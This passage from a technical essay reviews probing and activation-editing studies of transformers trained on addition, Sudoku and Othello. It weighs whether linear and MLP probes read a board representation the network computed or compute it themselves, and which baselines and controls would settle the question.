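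Because the sums never pass 999, a linear probe could derive the hundreds digit from ordinary encodings of the input digits. The linear probes failed at layers 1 and 2, so any copies of the input digits there must be in a form that linear probes cannot use well. The MLP probes may have worked from such copies, or they may have read something the network had computed.

None of the 720 probes in the study predicted an operand, so the layer curves don't show which of these explanations is correct. MLP probes for the operands' digits could show whether copies appear at layers 1 and 2 and fade at layer 3. An altered-rule control could test whether an MLP probe predicts the digits of $a - b$ equally well. Replacing the "=" vector after layer 2 could show whether the network then writes a different tens digit.

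Baeumel and colleagues also trained networks that wrote the hundreds digit first. These networks must determine whether a carry arrives from the lower places before they write anything. In the last layer, linear probes' accuracy on the tens digit rose from 0.12 to 0.69 in networks that read whole numbers and wrote digits, and from 0.11 to 0.29 in networks that read and wrote digits. This comparison keeps the problems and the architecture the same and changes only the information the network needs, so it is better evidence than a rise in accuracy with depth.

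The probe may still finish the calculation. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sums of the two units digits and the two tens digits, and let $c$ be the carry into the hundreds place. The quantity

$$v = s_2 + \frac{s_1}{10} - 10c$$

runs from 0 to 9.9, and its whole part is the tens digit of the answer. A linear probe can compute $v$ from the digits and the carry, and then pick the right whole number. The network therefore needs to compute only $c$, which it needs anyway for the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues interpret their result in a similar way. They think the tens digit is readable because the network needs the carry, and not because it sets out to represent the tens digit.

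### Layer curves in Sudoku

A probe can often read the operands at an earlier layer than the result. But Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a case where the derived variable is easier to read than the input. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions of Sudoku puzzles, where each token places one digit in one cell and a marker follows the clues. They then trained three kinds of linear probe at this marker in every layer.

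| What the probe predicts | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit in a given cell | 0.8, from layer 4 |
| Which digits could still go in a cell | 1.0, in layers 4–6 |
| Which rows, columns and boxes contain a digit | 1.0, in the middle layers |

If the marker held a clean copy of every clue, a linear probe could predict all three without error. A digit occurs at most once in a row, so a probe can compute whether the row contains it by adding nine yes-or-no values. A digit can still go in an empty cell if the corresponding total over the cell's row, column and box is zero.

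But the probes for single cells, which only have to read the clues, are right at most 80% of the time. The other probes therefore do not seem to use a complete, easily readable copy of the clues. However, the cell probes may have had less training data. They choose among nine digits with no option for an empty cell, so only puzzles with a clue in that cell can be used to train them.

Here the model may also gather the clues and compute the variable in the same step, because attention adds up vectors as it moves them. If each clue's vector has separate parts for its row, column and box, the sum already encodes which digits each row contains.

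Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the activations to make it look as if the next digit was already present in its row, column and box. In layer 4, this lowered the score of the correct move by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and changed the network's top choice in more than 99% of cases. The edit changed the top choice in at least 95% of cases in every layer they tested. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 did not work on later layers, and Kniazev and Fijalkow took this to mean that the representation first appears at layer 4. Because the edit also had large effects in the early layers, it is hard to confirm that starting point from the intervention. Repeating the edit in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the rows, columns and boxes.

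## Reading the board in Othello-playing networks

An Othello disc can change colour many times, while a Sudoku digit stays the same once placed, so a probe that works out the board from a list of moves has much more to compute in Othello. This makes a false positive less likely in Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of legal moves. Researchers have since probed this network in several ways, edited its activations and trained similar networks on other rules.

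### Occupied squares and colours

In row D, D4 starts black and D5 white. Suppose Black plays D6 and White plays D3, and that captures along other lines make both moves legal without changing this row. The final colors of D4 and D5 depend on which of the two moves comes first.

| Order of moves | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black D6, then White D3 | white | black | black | black |
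| White D3, then Black D6 | white | white | white | black |

If Black plays D6 first, it traps D5 between D4 and D6. White's disc on D3 then captures nothing in the row, because there is no white disc at the other end. If White plays D3 first, it traps D4 between D3 and D5, and Black's disc on D6 then captures nothing in the row.

Occupancy is a linear function of the move list and is the same in both cases. The colours of D4 and D5 also depend on the order of the moves.

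A linear probe could still get both cases right if its input recorded the turn of each move, because comparing two turn numbers takes one weighted sum. Captures along different lines are harder. For example, suppose a white disc has empty squares on all four sides. Black plays on two of these squares, on turns 21 and 23, and all other moves stay the same. Black traps the disc and turns it black by playing left then right, or above then below, but the disc stays white if Black plays left then below, or above then right.

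A linear probe with a separate weight for every move on every turn gets at least one of the four games wrong. The probe's lead is its score for "black" minus its score for "white". The first two games together contain left and above on turn 21, and right and below on turn 23. The last two games together contain exactly the same moves on the same turns, so the leads in each pair add up to the same total. If the probe got all four games right, that total would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second, which is impossible.

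### Probes for black, white and empty

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Its top prediction is illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games outside its training data was 0.02%.

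They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives error rates in per cent after five of the layers.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| MLP, untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
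| MLP, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

On average, about 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that identified the occupied squares perfectly but assigned their colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear probes on the trained network are at most about three percentage points better than that, and both kinds of probe on the untrained network are worse. Only the MLP probes on the trained network predict colours well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

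They also trained a network on about 110,000 games between expert players. It predicts an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and its MLP probes have an error of at least 9.4%. So the network that predicts illegal moves more often also has a board that is harder to read, although the two sets of probes used different games.

### What the untrained network rules out

The MLP probe's error is about 26% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, so an MLP probe of this size cannot learn to compute the board from what a random network retains of the moves. The comparison also makes it unlikely that overlap between training and test data explains the result. Li and colleagues split the pairs of activations and labels at random, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets, but the probes on the untrained network had the same advantage.

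An untrained network is a weak baseline if it preserves little of its input. With random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over all the moves so far and adds roughly the average of their vectors to the residual stream. This average depends on which moves have occurred but hardly at all on their order, and each move's share of it shrinks as the game goes on. In the row D example, no probe could tell the colour of D4 from such an average. A trained network could preserve the order much better, so the baseline does not rule out that the trained layer holds a clean list of moves and the probe computes the board from them.

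A stronger baseline would give the same MLP probe the full list of moves directly. With 60 possible moves on each of 59 turns, the list would be a one-hot code of 3,540 numbers. No published study appears to have run this baseline for the squares of the board.

The closest example is a baseline in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which studies networks that learn several variants of Othello. The baseline is a linear probe that takes one-hot codes for each move on each turn and estimates which of two sets of rules the game followed. Probes on the network's first four layers did no better than this baseline, while probes on the last four were about 90% accurate.

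An MLP probe given only the move list would probably predict the board's squares with much less than 98% accuracy. With one hidden layer, it would have to work out up to 59 moves at once, even though each capture depends on the colours left by earlier captures. Nanda points out that the task is hard even for the network, which cannot update the board one move at a time and has only about five layers to compute it. The probe might still do well early in the game and on discs that have never changed colour. Running this baseline would show how much of the accuracy of the MLP probe on the network's activations these easy cases could explain.

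A control task would not replace this baseline, because selectivity would be high whether the probe read the board or computed it from the moves, as with the carry.

### My discs and your discs

The linear probes failed mainly because of how Li and colleagues labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only about 75% accurate with "black", "white" and "empty".

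The relation between the two sets of labels is simple. For a given square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and 0 if the square is empty. Let $p$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

$$c = m \cdot p$$

is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. For occupied squares this is the exclusive-or that Nanda suspected the original MLP probe of computing.

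A linear probe on $m$ and $p$ can at best identify the empty squares and guess the colours, which gives an accuracy of about 76.5%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

An MLP probe needs only two hidden units per square:

$$|m + p| = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-p).$$

The result is 2 for a black disc, 1 for an empty square and 0 for a white disc. The output layer can turn these three values into three labels, as the probes for sums did earlier.

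Several findings support this explanation of the original MLP probe. Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on those with White to move, and both were almost perfect in the middle of the game. The two probes' directions for black versus white were nearly opposite. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped the two colours. He found a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd turns, and to the reverse on even turns.

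According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted this explanation, expecting the MLP probe to be computing something from a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

None of this directly shows what the hidden units of the original probe compute. But the linear probe with relative labels is more accurate than the MLP probe with absolute labels, so the MLP probe needs to compute only the exclusive-or. If that is all it computes, the network did the harder work of determining who owns each disc, and the probe added one step.

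### How much of the board could be copied

Identifying empty squares takes little computation. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads (parallel units in an attention module) in the first layer copy past moves to the current position. The vector a head writes for a move points roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square (average cosine similarity −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). After the first attention module, a probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

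This part of the probe's success therefore comes mostly from reading copied input. The colours of the occupied squares are a better test. Even if the 0.4% of errors all fall on occupied squares, the probe gets about 99.1% of their colours right.

Some of these colours could also come from copies. Nanda and colleagues and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) both report attention heads that collect only the moves of the player about to move, or only the opponent's. Together, such heads record who placed each disc. A linear probe can use this record to find the owner of every disc that still has its original colour, without information about captures. Hazineh and colleagues' probe was 90.8% accurate after one layer with relative labels, and much of that accuracy could come from this record.

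The network also has information about captures. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. The F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, rose from about 75 to 97 out of 100 over the layers. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs brought the network's predicted moves closer to the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors was 1.686 without the edit and 0.486 with it.

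### A column that seems to be out of place

The layer-by-layer results of Nanda and colleagues contain an apparent mistake that matters for the question of copying. They report 90.9% accuracy at the embedding, where the residual stream contains only the latest move and its turn number. Their linear and MLP probes for black and white reach only 62.2% and 63.4% there. A probe that gets all three labels right 90.9% of the time must also separate empty from occupied squares at least that accurately, but elsewhere they report that a probe at this point does so with only 76.8% accuracy.

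Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network, and their results suggest what happened. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes with relative labels, in per cent, in the order each study lists them.

| Study and its labels | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, embedding to layer 7 | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
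| Hazineh and colleagues, layers 1 to 8 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

No two entries in a column differ by more than 0.1 points. The row from Nanda and colleagues is probably off by one layer, so that the 90.9% belongs to the output of layer 1. Their MLP probe results do not seem to be off, since they give 88.6% after layer 1, close to the 88.7% that Li and colleagues' error rates imply. With the row corrected, the linear probe with relative labels still beats the MLP probe at every layer that both cover.

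The same study's untrained-network baseline is also hard to use. Probes on that network were right only 34–37% of the time, although always answering "empty" would be right for about half the squares. Li and colleagues' probes on an untrained network were right more than 70% of the time, so theirs is the more demanding comparison.

The corrected curve is some evidence that the probe doesn't merely read copied moves. Occupancy is almost fully readable after the first attention module, but accuracy with relative labels keeps rising until about layer 6. However, later attention modules could also cause this rise by bringing in clearer information about move order.

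### Editing the board

If the network computes its moves from the board the probe reads, editing that board should change the moves. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until their MLP probe gave a different colour for it. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because information from before the edit would otherwise have interfered. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

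Their measure takes the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves, and counts an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, the average number of errors was 2.68 without an edit and 0.12 with one.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the adjustment with a single addition. To change a disc from the opponent's to the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 cases.

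| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with the MLP probe | Edit with the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move among the top predictions replaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at least 95% of cases had none.

These results answer an objection that no accuracy score could, namely that the layer holds only a list of moves and the probe works out the board from it, while the network finds legal moves in some other way. If that were so, there would be no reason for the probe's directions to produce the right new moves. The edit also works on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 of these, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A change to the copied list, with the network computing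 everything again from different moves, would not explain this result, because no list of legal moves leads to such a board.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) includes both requirements in its definition. A network uses a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the process behind its data, and further conditions check that the model is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The edits are evidence that Othello-GPT meets the first requirement, and the missing baseline on the full move list is relevant to whether it meets the second.

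A probe can read the board where the network does not use it. Hazineh and colleagues edited the board in one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were about 99.5% accurate there. Too few layers may remain at that point to turn a changed board into new moves, which is how Li and colleagues explain the weak effect of edits in late layers. Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer network, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes read its board about as well as they read the larger network's board after one layer, but editing it did not change the moves as predicted. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer did use its board.

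The full network does not always depend on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this happened more often as the game went on. They suspect that simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty, for instance that an empty square surrounded by the right discs is probably a legal move. In late positions, edits to the represented board still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the board continued to affect the output.

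### Can an edit be as misleading as a probe?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that interventions can mislead in much the same way as a strong probe. They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map from the activations to a new set of numbers, and assigns some of these numbers to each variable of the algorithm. The researcher then replaces the numbers for one variable with those from another input, maps the result back to activations and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the test counts as a success.

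Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a suitable map exists for essentially any algorithm and any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that each layer retains the whole input and that, for any required output, each layer has an activation vector that produces it. After the replacement, some numbers come from one input and the rest from another. Each part contains enough information to identify the input it came from, so the map can translate the combination into an activation vector that gives the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, much as an MLP probe can carry out addition itself.

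Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the test succeeded in 100% of cases on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a smaller task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, it succeeded in over 80% of cases on an untrained network.

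The objection has limits. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect success only once the model had finished training, so restricting the test to linear maps kept it informative. Sutter and colleagues also stress that their theorem proves only that a map exists, not that training can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Their results weaken this reassurance, since they measured success on held-out examples. In one case, though, even their nonlinear maps stayed near chance, which they attribute to the maps' limited size.

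The Othello edits are much less exposed to this problem. Nanda and colleagues only added a vector to the activations. More importantly, they trained the probe only to predict the board, not to change the network's moves, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the replacements succeed. The network's moves after an Othello edit therefore test the probe on something it was not trained on. The same is true of Li and colleagues' edits, although their MLP probe is nonlinear. The researchers adjusted the strength of the edits and chose which layers to edit, but a few settings could hardly produce the right set of legal moves for a thousand different boards.

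### Tensor product probes

In 2026, research on Othello networks turned from whether the board is present to how the network stores it. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from shared parts. Their probe first turns the activations linearly into a small matrix $B$. It has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and gives square $s$ and label $c$ the score

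$$r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

The new probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to about the same size reduced its accuracy to 85%. Edits based on the new probe brought the number of errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edit in every test case, which makes success easier.

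Their baselines show the risk of relying on accuracy. In one, they replaced the network's activations with random codes, giving each combination of square and colour its own random vector and adding up the vectors for a board. A probe on these sums was also 99% accurate. But the probe's vectors for the squares reflected the layout of the board much better when it used the real network. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were for the real network, against 24% for the random codes.

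These results make it less likely that the board's structure comes from the probe alone. But the random codes contain the finished board, so they cannot test whether a probe could compute the board from the moves. Lee and colleagues also say that they do not claim the network itself uses this kind of factorisation.

### Networks that know several sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues come closer to an altered-rule control. They trained networks on two games at once, with 20 million sequences from each. In a variant called DelFlank, a player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The game also starts from a different position, and a move is legal on any square next to one of the player's own discs. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

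On such lists, probes for the classic board were about 99% accurate at layer 5, while probes for the DelFlank board were about 67% accurate. The DelFlank probes had been highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. If they worked by applying the DelFlank rules to copied moves, they should have done well on these lists too. The drop suggests they read a board that the network usually computes in DelFlank games but not for these lists.

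Another possible reason for the drop is that random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in classic Othello for long. Of 20 million, only about 19 would still be legal in both games at move 10, so the probes had hardly any similar examples to learn from.

Chawla and colleagues also added a vector at layer 2 that pushed the network towards treating the game as DelFlank. The accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%, even though the moves in the input stayed the same. This is consistent with the network computing more of the DelFlank board. However, the vector may also have made the activations more like those the probe was trained on, which could raise its accuracy even if the probe was computing the board itself.

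In another variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. When a list of moves was legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip, the network kept information about the board under each game's rules, so probes could partly recover either one. Probe directions from one game also worked almost as well for editing the other game's board as that game's own directions did. An altered-rule control could therefore fail to detect the board in such a network.

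A stricter control would train a new probe to predict NoMidFlip boards from a network that had seen only classic games. The two rules agree whenever a trapped line has at most two discs, so most squares would have the same colour under both, and the comparison would have to use only the squares where the boards differ.
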